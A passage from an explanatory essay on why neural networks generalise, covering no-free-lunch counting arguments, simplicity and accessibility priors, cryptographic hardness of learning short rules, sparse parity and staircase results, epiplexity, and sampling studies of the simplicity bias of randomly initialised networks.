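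A learner can't determine from the data alone which language to use. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting.

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and therefore k^n possible target functions. The learner is given the right answers for m of the inputs. Since each of the remaining n − m inputs can have any of the k answers, k^(n−m) targets agree with the answers given. For any unseen input and any answer, k^(n−m−1) of these targets give that answer. So if we average over all k^n targets with equal weight, every learner has an accuracy of exactly 1/k on the unseen inputs. David Wolpert published the best-known form of this result in 1996, in which the average for yes-or-no questions is 50%.

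Three switches, for instance, give eight possible rows. If a learner has seen five of the rows, there are eight ways to fill in the other three, and each unseen row is a yes in four of those ways and a no in the other four. In the earlier example of a function on the numbers from 0 to 18 that leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, about 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and each of the 19 possible values at 0 occurs in about 15 quintillion of them.

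A learner that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. Averaged over all possible targets with equal weight, a learner that prefers the shortest description does exactly as well as one that prefers the longest. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible target. A learner does well when it favours the targets it actually faces.

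Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't show which biases work, because the same count applies to whole problems. If each past problem is one observation, then after any number of problems, every possible function for the next one is still consistent with the record, and none is more common than another. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function on the numbers from 0 to 18, with every function equally common, and a creature survives a test only if its answer is right. Of the creatures that survive three tests, only one in 19 survives a fourth on a new input, the same fraction as without selection. Selection produces useful creatures only if the initial population already favours some functions.

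### How far real data are from the average

The theorem's average gives equal weight to every target, and nearly all targets have no pattern. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by at least 20 bits. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are nothing like this because they tend to have low complexity, and that neural networks also favor low complexity.

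They tested the claim about data by compressing labels. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method uses these probabilities to produce a short file from which the true labels can be recovered. The total size includes this file, the compressed weights of the network and the code that unpacks everything. For most of the tabular datasets (rows and columns of facts, as in a spreadsheet) and for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the total was well below the size of the labels written out directly. Uniformly random labels could practically never be compressed this much.

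This shows convincingly that the uniform average doesn't describe real tasks, but the test is easy to pass. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of 50,000 yes-or-no labels. It saves about 0.029 bits per label, or 1,450 bits in total. If describing the classifier takes 1,000 bits, the 450 bits left would arise by chance less than once in 10^135 tries. Even a mediocre classifier can therefore refute the uniform average, so refuting it does not show that the true rule is short.

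A harder question is whether one language suits many kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues turned tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into small images with one pixel per column, and trained image networks on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so the networks' design should have been a handicap. The networks still generalized well, and an error bound based on their compressed size came close to the measured error. This is good evidence that the bias of image networks is useful beyond images.

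This bias may still not be the best one for tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. Both findings can be true, since a bias can be much better than none and still be poorly suited to the task.

Goldblum and colleagues also measured how probable GPT-3 finds various number sequences. They defined complexity with a small language of arithmetic expressions, which contains addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. The expression (2 + i) × i, for example, produces 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest expression for it grew, and the larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. (Untrained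 language models also favoured repetitive sequences.)

The choice of language limits this result too. "Double the last number" is a very simple rule to most people, but no expression in the language can produce 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on indefinitely, because the value of every expression grows no faster than some fixed power of i. The experiment shows that GPT-3 favours sequences that are simple in one reasonable language, which is weaker than a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity in general.

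Wilson (2025) builds on this work in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that a learner should be able to express almost any function while preferring some to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. In one experiment, he fitted degree-15 polynomials and penalized higher powers more heavily than lower ones. On datasets of different sizes and difficulty, the penalized polynomials did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial.

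The penalty works because polynomials suit those curves. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a function that is 0 for the numbers 0 to 9 and 10 for the numbers 10 to 18. It takes only a few words to describe, but as a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 19 it has degree 18. That is the highest degree any function on these numbers can need, so a learner that preferred low powers would reach it last.

Wilson's best evidence that networks are simple in a usable sense comes from researchers who compressed an image network with millions of weights and proved, with at least 95% confidence, that its error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%. This bound is informative, whereas writing out every weight of the small Inception network gives a bound of 73,000%, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. The 16.6% bound also answers the complaint of Zhang and colleagues that such networks aren't simple by any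 formal measure.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data have structure, but they ask in which language the data's complexity is low, and why that language should be used. They argue that past success can't justify the choice, because the no-free-lunch counting argument applies to past problems too. They are right about that, but explaining why networks learn arithmetic doesn't require justifying the choice. It is enough that arithmetic is in fact short in a language that networks favour, even without a proof from first principles that it had to be. The reply by Goldblum and colleagues removes the no-free-lunch objection to the simplicity argument, but how well the language networks favour matches one in which the data are simple still has to be measured task by task.

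### Why no computable learner is universal

A learner that worked in every language would avoid the question. Putnam's 1963 argument rules out such a learner if it has to run on a computer. Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal method for all inductive reasoning. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam required any such method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. In the proof that no method can do both, the next bit is always one to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 50%. The proof is easiest to follow with a simple predictor.

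One simple predictor estimates the chance of a 1 as (ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2). It starts at 1/2, so we pick 0. The estimate falls to 1/3, so we pick 1. It returns to 1/2, and we pick 0 again. The resulting sequence, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, has an obvious pattern, but the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so it never does better than guessing. We could add a test for alternation, but the improved predictor would still do badly on some other sequence.

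The program for the bad sequence is the predictor's own program plus a few lines. If a learner's code takes 100,000 bits, a program barely longer than that can generate the sequence the learner fails to predict, however long the sequence runs. Ten million bits of such a sequence can be compressed almost a hundredfold, and the learner still can't predict them. Nobody expects airline data to look like this. But such sequences show that low Kolmogorov complexity, which Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues emphasize, is not enough for a real learner to succeed, because the data must be simple in a way that the particular learner can use.

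Solomonoff's method detects every computable pattern because it is not itself computable. Sterkenburg asks whether Putnam's two conditions could both be met if the computability requirement were weaker, for example if a computer only had to approach the right prediction through ever better estimates. He shows that a version of Putnam's argument applies to each weaker requirement, and concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

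Sterkenburg objects to the common response that real systems approximate Solomonoff's ideal, because *every* computable predictor counts as an approximation. For any such predictor, we can design a universal language in which it is so easy to reach that it is the only program that runs within a given limit on computing time. Saying that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative unless we specify the universal language. Any approximation that a computer can run also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its success on every computable pattern.

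Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to Solomonoff's proof because of a property called *dominance*. The mixture gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any given program gives it, and this holds for any positive starting weights. He adds that the same family of predictors can be described mathematically in other ways, in which the link between high probability and short programs disappears.

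This is right about the long run, but the weights matter for any fixed amount of data. If a rule starts with a weight of 2^(−200), the mixture loses at most 200 bits more than the rule does. In a language where the same rule takes 10,200 bits, that bound rises to 10,200 bits. A predictor that assigns 50% every time loses only 1,000 bits over 1,000 observations, so at that point the weaker bound doesn't show that the mixture beats guessing. Dominance ensures that the learner eventually predicts about as well as the rule, but how long this takes depends on the language. Since every actual network trains on finite data, an explanation of its success has to address the choice of language.

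### Simple classes and simple rules

The choice of language also matters for an objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues. They argue that newer explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of *single* rules without a theorem to support this, since the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a *class* of rules.

A class of rules can have either kind of simplicity without the other. The family of curves sin(αx) has one adjustable number and a very short formula. Yet any number of points can be placed so that, for every way of giving them yes-or-no labels, some value of α fits. The family therefore has unlimited capacity, and the complexity is in the digits of α. Conversely, a class can have low capacity even though every rule in it is complicated.

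Suppose that before seeing any data, we generate 1,000 random answer tables for the 20 switches. Each takes 1,048,576 bits to write out, but if we number them from 1 to 1,000, we can name each one with 10 bits. By the Occam bound, if one of these tables fits about 1,150 examples, we can be 99% confident that its error is at most 1%. This guarantee is as strong as it would be for 1,000 elegant formulas. But none of the tables will fit. If the true rule is the one about odd numbers, the chance that any of them matches 1,150 examples is below one in 10^340.

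For any code fixed in advance, the bound protects the learner from being misled by a rule that fits the data. It gives no reason to expect that a rule with a short description in that code will fit. That depends on whether the code suits the problem, which is an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about the compression bounds Wilson relies on, which are informative only if the rules that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code.

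Such bounds have some explanatory value. Once someone has compressed a trained network with a code chosen beforehand and measured its small size, the guarantee follows without any further assumption about the data. The bounds do not explain why a compressible network fitted the data or why training found it.

### Accessibility

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that no language is simplest in an absolute sense, but they think there is still a principled choice. They propose replacing simplicity with *accessibility*, which is how short a description can be for someone who already has certain information. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection needs only a brief command to get it, and a person who knows the play needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner already has that learner's *information vantage point*.

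Formally, they give Solomonoff's programs access to a store of background information, q. Let x be the data and p the code of a rival predictor. Their main theorem is

loss of the mixture with access to q − loss of the rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + a constant.

Here I_q(p : x) is how many fewer bits it takes to describe x with both p and q than with q alone. The constant depends only on the reference computer. This is the exact form of the earlier result about rivals whose code already contains information about the data. Such information now helps a rival only if q lacks it, and the authors prove that no short program can create it.

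This deals with much of the translation problem. If q already contains an interpreter for a useful language, a program doesn't need to spell out the interpreter's 10,000 bits. A command of 20 characters, or 160 bits, can fetch it, and 1,000 observations can easily outweigh 160 bits. But simplicity now depends on the learner's background information, so two learners can rank the same rules differently and both be right to do so.

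As a standard for rational prediction, I_q improves on the bare preference for short programs because it gives a reason to favour one language over another. It explains less about actual networks, because the ideal learner has unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the design behind current language models. Sterkenburg's objection to approximations still applies to anything that runs on a real computer. Ebtekar and colleagues also say that it remains to be seen whether networks favour short programs in general, and how this would affect practical training methods.

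### Rules that people wrote

Formal domains look like a favourable case for the simplicity explanation, because people designed the symbols of arithmetic and programming and kept the notation that made common rules short. Nobody designed pixels to shorten the rule for recognizing a cat. Formal notation also serves thousands of rules, so the effort of learning it is spread across them.

Unlike an untrained network, a language model trained on textbooks and code already has access to human notation, so a new rule in that notation may need only a short description. This supports the simplicity argument for such models, but much of the credit then belongs to the people who wrote the training text.

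A rule that can be written compactly also isn't necessarily short for the network. The odd-number rule takes one line of code, but that line uses a loop. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't run many of the short algorithms that would generalize well. They cite work in which transformers learned shortcuts for problems that call for repeated steps. Letting a model write out intermediate steps loosens this limit, because the model can carry out a long procedure a little at a time.

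Even the order of the digits can affect how simple a procedure a network needs to compute the same function. The schoolbook method of addition works from right to left, but a language model usually writes the leftmost digit first. That digit can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. If the model writes the answer backwards, it can use the simpler schoolbook method and keep track of one carry at a time.

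## Short rules that are hard to find

Even if a target is short in the learner's own language and the data rule out all its rivals, the learner still has to find it. The most direct method is to try every program in order of length. A computer that tested 10^18 programs per second would take about 5 × 10^34 years to get through the 1.6 × 10^60 strings of 200 bits. The argument therefore works only if there is a much faster way to find the target from the examples. For some short rules, there are good reasons to think that no such method exists.

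### Levin search

Trying programs one at a time also fails if one of them runs forever. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's method rigorous, published a solution in 1973. His search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of K bits a fraction 2^(−K) of the computing time. If that program needs t steps to produce an answer and check it, the search finds the answer after about 2^K × t steps in total. Adding one bit to the program's length or doubling its running time doubles this total. *Levin complexity* combines length and time as the smallest value of K + log₂ t among the programs that do the job.

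Counting running time as well as length can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes 2^60 steps, while another has 40 bits and takes 2^10 steps. The first is shorter, but adding the base-2 logarithm of its running time to its length gives 80, compared with 50 for the second. At a billion steps per second, Levin search would get an answer from the 40-bit program in about 13 days and from the 20-bit program in about 38 million years.

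A simpler measure, *time-bounded complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that finishes within a fixed number of steps. Like Levin complexity, it excludes short programs that are too slow to use. Neither measure guarantees that a learner can find a short, fast program.

### Rules with a secret key

Cryptographers design such programs deliberately. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random key into a much longer string, which no efficient test can tell apart from a record of coin tosses. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. In the mid-1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn any such generator into a *pseudorandom function*, which gives an answer for every input. Their construction runs a generator that doubles the length of its key, then keeps the left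 half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. That half becomes the key for the next round, which uses the next bit of the input, and so on. A 50-bit input takes only 50 rounds, and the first bit of the final string can serve as a yes-or-no answer.

The whole rule is a few lines of code and a key of, say, 128 bits. If the learner already knows the code, the Occam bound guarantees 99% accuracy with 99% confidence from about 9,300 examples. Little more than 128 examples will usually leave only one possible key. But trying all 3.4 × 10^38 keys would take about 11 trillion years at 10^18 keys per second.

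Even a cleverer learner can't predict the answers without finding the key. No learner can predict a truly random function on new inputs better than chance. If an efficient learner could predict the pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance, it could be used as an efficient test to distinguish the two, and the construction rules out any such test.

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this kind of result to families of rules not designed for secrecy. They showed that if certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard, no efficient method can learn all small logical formulas, or all shallow circuits of threshold gates, from examples. A threshold gate is a simple artificial neuron, so under the same assumption, some small neural networks compute functions that no efficient learner could recover from examples of their output.

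These results depend on unproven assumptions, though much of modern encryption relies on them too. They also show only that *some* rules in a family are hard to learn, and the rules of arithmetic may not be among them. Still, they are strong evidence that a preference for short rules, enough data and a realistic amount of computation won't always recover a short target. The program-synthesis hypothesis, which treats training as a feasible search for simple programs, can't hold for every simple program either.

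Short rules can be hard to find even when the complexity measure also counts running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output of a pseudorandom generator has low Levin complexity and time-bounded complexity, because the program that produces it is short and fast. Yet the output looks almost completely random to an efficient observer without the key.

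### Finding a hidden parity

A simpler example, called a *sparse parity*, applies the odd-number rule for light switches to only a few secretly chosen switches in a row of 50. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 switches and about 10.3 billion ways to choose 10, so we can specify any choice of 3 with 15 bits and any choice of 10 with 34 bits.

Linear algebra finds the subset quickly. We give each switch an unknown number, which is 1 if the switch is in the subset and 0 otherwise. In each example, the unknowns for the switches that are on have an odd sum if the answer is yes and an even sum if it is no. Suppose there are three switches, and the answer is yes when 1 and 2 are on, yes when 2 and 3 are on, and no when all three are on. Comparing the first and last examples shows that switch 3 is in the subset. The second example then shows that switch 2 is not, so by the first example switch 1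 is. For 50 switches, 60 random examples determine the subset with a probability above 99.9%, whatever its size, and solving the equations takes roughly 50³, or 125,000, elementary steps.

This method needs correct labels, because it combines the equations and one false equation spoils the result. If 5% of the labels are wrong, 50 random examples are all correct about 8% of the time, so a solver can try again with different examples. With 1,000 switches, the chance of drawing 1,000 correct examples is less than one in 10^22. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports a common belief that, for a subset of k out of n switches, even slight noise makes the number of steps grow as n raised to a power proportional to k. Several encryption schemes rely on this belief.

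A learner that only uses statistical averages struggles even when every label is correct. It can guess a subset and measure how often that guess gives the right answer. The true subset is always right, but any other subset is right exactly half the time, even if it contains nine of the ten correct switches, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer. In the standard model of such learners, where every average is slightly noisy, finding the subset takes on the order of n^k queries, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify it.

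Gradient descent resembles this kind of learner because each update averages over a batch of examples, but the similarity has limits. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, given initial weights built for that purpose. They also proved that gradient descent with large enough batches can efficiently learn parities only if the subset size stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. The first result depends on specially built weights, so it is weak evidence about training that starts from ordinary random ones.

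### What networks do with parities

Barak and colleagues tested ordinary training on 10, 20 and 30 inputs, with hidden subsets of two, three and four inputs. They used 15 network configurations and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, for some choice of learning rate, at least five of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 updates. The number of updates grew roughly as fast as a learner based on averages would require, so the networks came close to the limit for such learners but did not exceed it.

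In most runs, the error hardly changed for a long time and then suddenly fell. Barak and colleagues found that the weights were steadily changing in the right direction long before the accuracy improved, which suggests that the network was not searching blindly until it made a lucky guess. A blind search would also sometimes succeed early, but they saw no early successes in a million runs.

The reason is a small difference in the updates. Take a single artificial neuron whose weights all start at 1, and a hidden subset of four switches. The first update to each weight depends on how strongly a parity correlates with the statement "at least half the switches are on". For a switch in the subset, this is the parity of the other three switches in the subset. For any other switch, it is the parity of that switch and the four in the subset, and the correlation is weaker. The weights for the four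 switches in the subset therefore get slightly larger updates. With n switches and a subset of k, detecting this difference takes about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring constant factors. For 50 switches, that is 125,000 examples for a subset of four, but about 2 × 10^15 for a subset of ten.

These experiments also complicate the idea that networks find simple rules because they favour them from the start. Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a random network starting out close to any sparse parity shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. The networks still found the rule because the gradient contained a weak signal about it. How easily training finds a rule can therefore differ from how likely the untrained network was to compute it.

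### Staircase functions

If the target gives partial credit, even a large parity can become easy to learn. Write each switch as −1 if it is on and +1 if it is off. The product x₁x₂…x₁₀ is then −1 when an odd number of those ten switches are on, and +1 otherwise. A *staircase function* adds up a series of such products, each with one more factor:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network, with 30 inputs, on both targets. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the single product of ten inputs. During training on the staircase, it learned x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and so on up to the full product.

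With the single product, a learner has to choose among about 30 million subsets without any sign of progress. With the staircase, it can find one switch at a time, with 30 candidates for the first and 21 for the last, or 255 in total. Yet the staircase takes longer to describe, because naming ten switches out of 30 takes 25 bits, while naming them in order, as the staircase requires, takes 47. Ranking the two targets by description length would therefore wrongly predict that the staircase is harder to learn.

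Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty by the *leap*, the largest number of new inputs that the learner has to discover at once when it takes the terms in the best order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the single product has a leap of 10. They conjecture that, for targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs, the number of updates grows roughly as the total number of inputs raised to one less than the leap. With 100 inputs, a product of six inputs would take about 10^10 updates, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Adding the product of the first three as a separate term would cut this to about 10^4. They prove a version for two-layer networks and a restricted class of targets, with some changes to the usual training method. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that a leap of at most 1 is necessary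 and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn quickly.

The premise about computation therefore depends on more than the target's length. A learner that improves gradually needs signs of progress along the way. Guessing part of a safe's combination gives no such sign, because the safe stays locked, whereas a beginner at chess can win more games just by learning not to lose the queen.

### Writing out the steps

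Training data can also supply this partial credit by including intermediate answers. Suppose the data for a hidden subset of ten switches include the parity of the first two chosen switches, then the first three, and so on up to all ten. To find the first pair, a learner has to search at most 1,225 possibilities. Each later answer combines the previous one with one new switch, so each step has at most 48 candidates. The total is 1,581 possibilities, compared with 10.3 billion if the data include only the final answer.

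Theorems about trained networks show the same contrast. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), the target is a parity of half the input bits. When training includes labels for the intermediate results, the number of updates needed grows only polynomially with the input length. Without those labels, the error stays close to 50% for nearly all such parities unless the number of updates is exponential. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a sparse parity in a single update if it sees the correct earlier steps during training. It can also learn efficiently from its own generated steps if extra data help it check them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable guarantee for the parity of all the input bits when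 the model writes out the steps, and a much weaker one when it doesn't.

Extra space for working, called a scratchpad, is not enough by itself. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a list of links forms either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points, and the model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so a small part of the list can't distinguish them. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 updates. For a variant of the task, and under some technical assumptions, they proved that a scratchpad doesn't help a model that hasn't been trained on what to write there.

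Training on well-chosen steps did help. When each step depended only on the result of the previous one, models that had learned parity on inputs of up to 30 bits also handled inputs of 50 to 55 bits. This is evidence that the models recovered structure as well as generalized, but the people who designed the steps had already solved part of the problem. Language models trained on textbooks get similar help from the worked solutions in them.

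### Short rules and fast play

In chess and Go, the short rule for perfect play is easy to find but takes too long to run. The rule, called *minimax*, is to follow every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, then work backwards, choosing the best result for whichever player is to move. It takes only a few lines of code. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, so a computer finishes almost at once. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has around 10^120 possible games.

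A practical player must therefore use a faster program, which may be much longer. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses a network with tens of millions of weights. Storing ten million weights at 32 bits each takes 320 million bits. This overstates how much the network has learned, since a shorter description may be enough, but it is still far more than minimax needs. The weights replace most of the search with knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

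Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect chess play on larger and larger boards takes exponential time, so no efficient program plays perfectly on all of them. No one has proved that a short, fast and perfect program is impossible for the ordinary board. But if perfect play is also impractical to compute there, no feasible amount of training will make a network play by the shortest correct rule. The network can at best learn a good approximation, which can fail in unusual positions, as has happened with some strong game-playing systems.

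The premise that the target has a short description is therefore ambiguous for games. It is true of perfect play if running time is unlimited. A learner with a time limit has a different target, the best player that can run within that limit, and that player may not be simple, even though the rules of the game are short.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. They call it *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the possible data X and finish within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length |P| to the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities:

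|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Its length |P*| is the epiplexity of the data, and the rest of the total is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what P* cannot predict. A string of a million coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy. A long string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. When programs must be efficient, the output of a pseudorandom generator is almost all entropy.

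Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on *elementary cellular automata* and showed that the length of the source can reveal little about what a model will learn. In these automata, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the rule. Given a row of 64 cells, the transformers had to predict its state 48 steps later. They mastered rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as computation increased. Only rule 54 had high epiplexity, although all three rules have the same length and take equally long to simulate.

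More computation can also change which program is best. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out an intermediate row every four steps. With little computation, direct prediction gave the smaller total, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models were learning about the moving patterns that rule 54 produces and how they collide. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule itself. The researchers consider this case unusual, and with natural data they expect more computation to reveal more structure rather than a simpler rule.

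A learner may even need a longer program than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, in which a model has to work out the killer's name from the evidence to predict it, whereas the author could choose the killer first and then write the clues. They tested this by applying rule 30 for four steps and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the model. As more cells were hidden, the epiplexity rose and the computation needed for training grew exponentially.

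Epiplexity may also help explain which data teach skills that carry over to other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves written before the final board, and others on games with the final board written first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both groups of models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first models were clearly better at judging who was ahead. They warn that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

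Measuring epiplexity is difficult because nobody can search through all programs. The simplest estimate sums the gap between a network's loss and its final value over the course of training, much like the method Yang and colleagues used for image labels. A more rigorous method trains one network on examples generated by another. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, although the two mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither provides a low-compute signal for training a network directly. The theory is also limited so far. Assuming that secure encryption is possible, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, much slower than their estimates for natural data.

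With a time limit, the simplicity argument becomes the claim that training favours the program with the best balance of length and accuracy among those the learner can run within that limit. This is more plausible for chess than the claim that a network finds the shortest correct rule, and it allows a successful network to be large. But the definition of epiplexity limits the time needed to run a program, not the time needed to find it. For a pseudorandom function with one fixed key, the best program would contain the 128-bit key. Finzi and colleagues avoid this case in their theorem by treating the key as random, but a learner facing one particular key would still have no efficient way to find that program.

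## Measuring the bias in neural networks

Some functions correspond to far more settings of a network's weights than others. If those functions tend to be simple, the network favours simplicity even before training starts. Researchers can check this by repeatedly giving a network random weights and recording the function it computes. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates P(f), the network's *prior over functions*.

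### Networks with random weights

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports this measurement for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not repeat a function.

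A few functions came up repeatedly. The frequency of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), which gives about 1% for the most common function and 0.01% for the hundredth. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference. If the same curve holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, of which ten billion draws can directly show only about eight.

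Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so the researchers used a substitute to compare probability with simplicity. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which is based on the same idea as zip compression. A program reads the string from left to right and counts the new patterns. A string that keeps repeating 01 has very few, while a record of coin tosses has many. All the common functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, so the result does not depend on a single measure, although each measure still relies on one particular way of describing functions.

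The results fit a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for many kinds of systems that turn inputs into outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the complexity estimate, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. To see why such a bound holds, suppose a function comes up once in 1,000 draws. A code that gives common functions short names can name it with about 10 bits. Anyone who knows the network's design can reconstruct this code by working through the possible weights, so the design and the 10-bit name together describe the function. If the design is simple, this description is short, which means the function is simple too.

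The argument does not work in reverse, because a simple function can be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't prove that networks have a bias. The bound would hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. The evidence for the bias comes from the sampling.

They also used the prior to calculate PAC-Bayes error guarantees for image networks. The guarantee depends on the probability that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly. This probability is far too small to measure by sampling, so they estimated it with a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical model that matches the behaviour of infinitely wide random networks. For 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the guarantee for a convolutional network was an error of at most 13.4%, and the measured error was 2.3%. The guarantee corresponds to a probability of roughly 2^(−2,000),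 compared with 2^(−10,000) if coin tosses chose the labels. A code based on the network's prior would therefore need only about 2,000 bits to describe the 10,000 labels.

For CIFAR-10 photographs, again split into two groups, the guaranteed maximum error was 48.5% and the measured error was 32%. The same calculation gives about 9,500 bits, only slightly fewer than the 10,000 needed to write out the labels. The untrained network's prior therefore explains much of the success on digits, but this calculation gives little reason to expect success on photographs.

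### Weakening the bias

Even if simple functions are more probable, some other property of networks could explain their accuracy on new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the bias. They again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, but with a network of ten layers of 40 units each. The units apply *tanh*, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

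The starting weights came from a bell curve with a spread of either 1 or 8. With a spread of 8, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs, so similar inputs often get unrelated answers. The network still favours simple functions, but less strongly than with a spread of 1. In networks with the more common ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, changing the spread hardly affects this bias.

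The researchers trained both versions to fit 64 of the 128 cases perfectly and tested them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 different starting points for each target. On simple targets, the version with a spread of 1 made far fewer mistakes than the version with a spread of 8. It typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the other version learned one more complex. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training cases did no better than chance on any target.

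The version with a spread of 8 overfits because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The table compares simple functions with functions 50 bits more complex, of which there are about 2^50 times as many.

| Strength of the bias, α | How much likelier one simple function is than one complex function | How much likelier the complex functions are as a group |
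|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 times | equally likely |
| 0.9 | 3.5 × 10^13 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 34 million times | 34 million times |
| 0 | equally likely | 10^15 times |

With α = 0.9, any one simple function is still trillions of times more likely than any one complex function, yet a random draw produces a complex function 32 times as often. The preference for simple functions makes up for how few of them there are only when α is close to 1. In the network with a spread of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. That is a factor of about 2^83, which is too small to make up for the scarcity of simple functions among the 2^128 functions.

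As in the Occam bound, a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for an error of 10% and 64 examples. The researchers calculated this probability for the most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the measured prior. The product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found, for both versions of the network and several sizes of training set.

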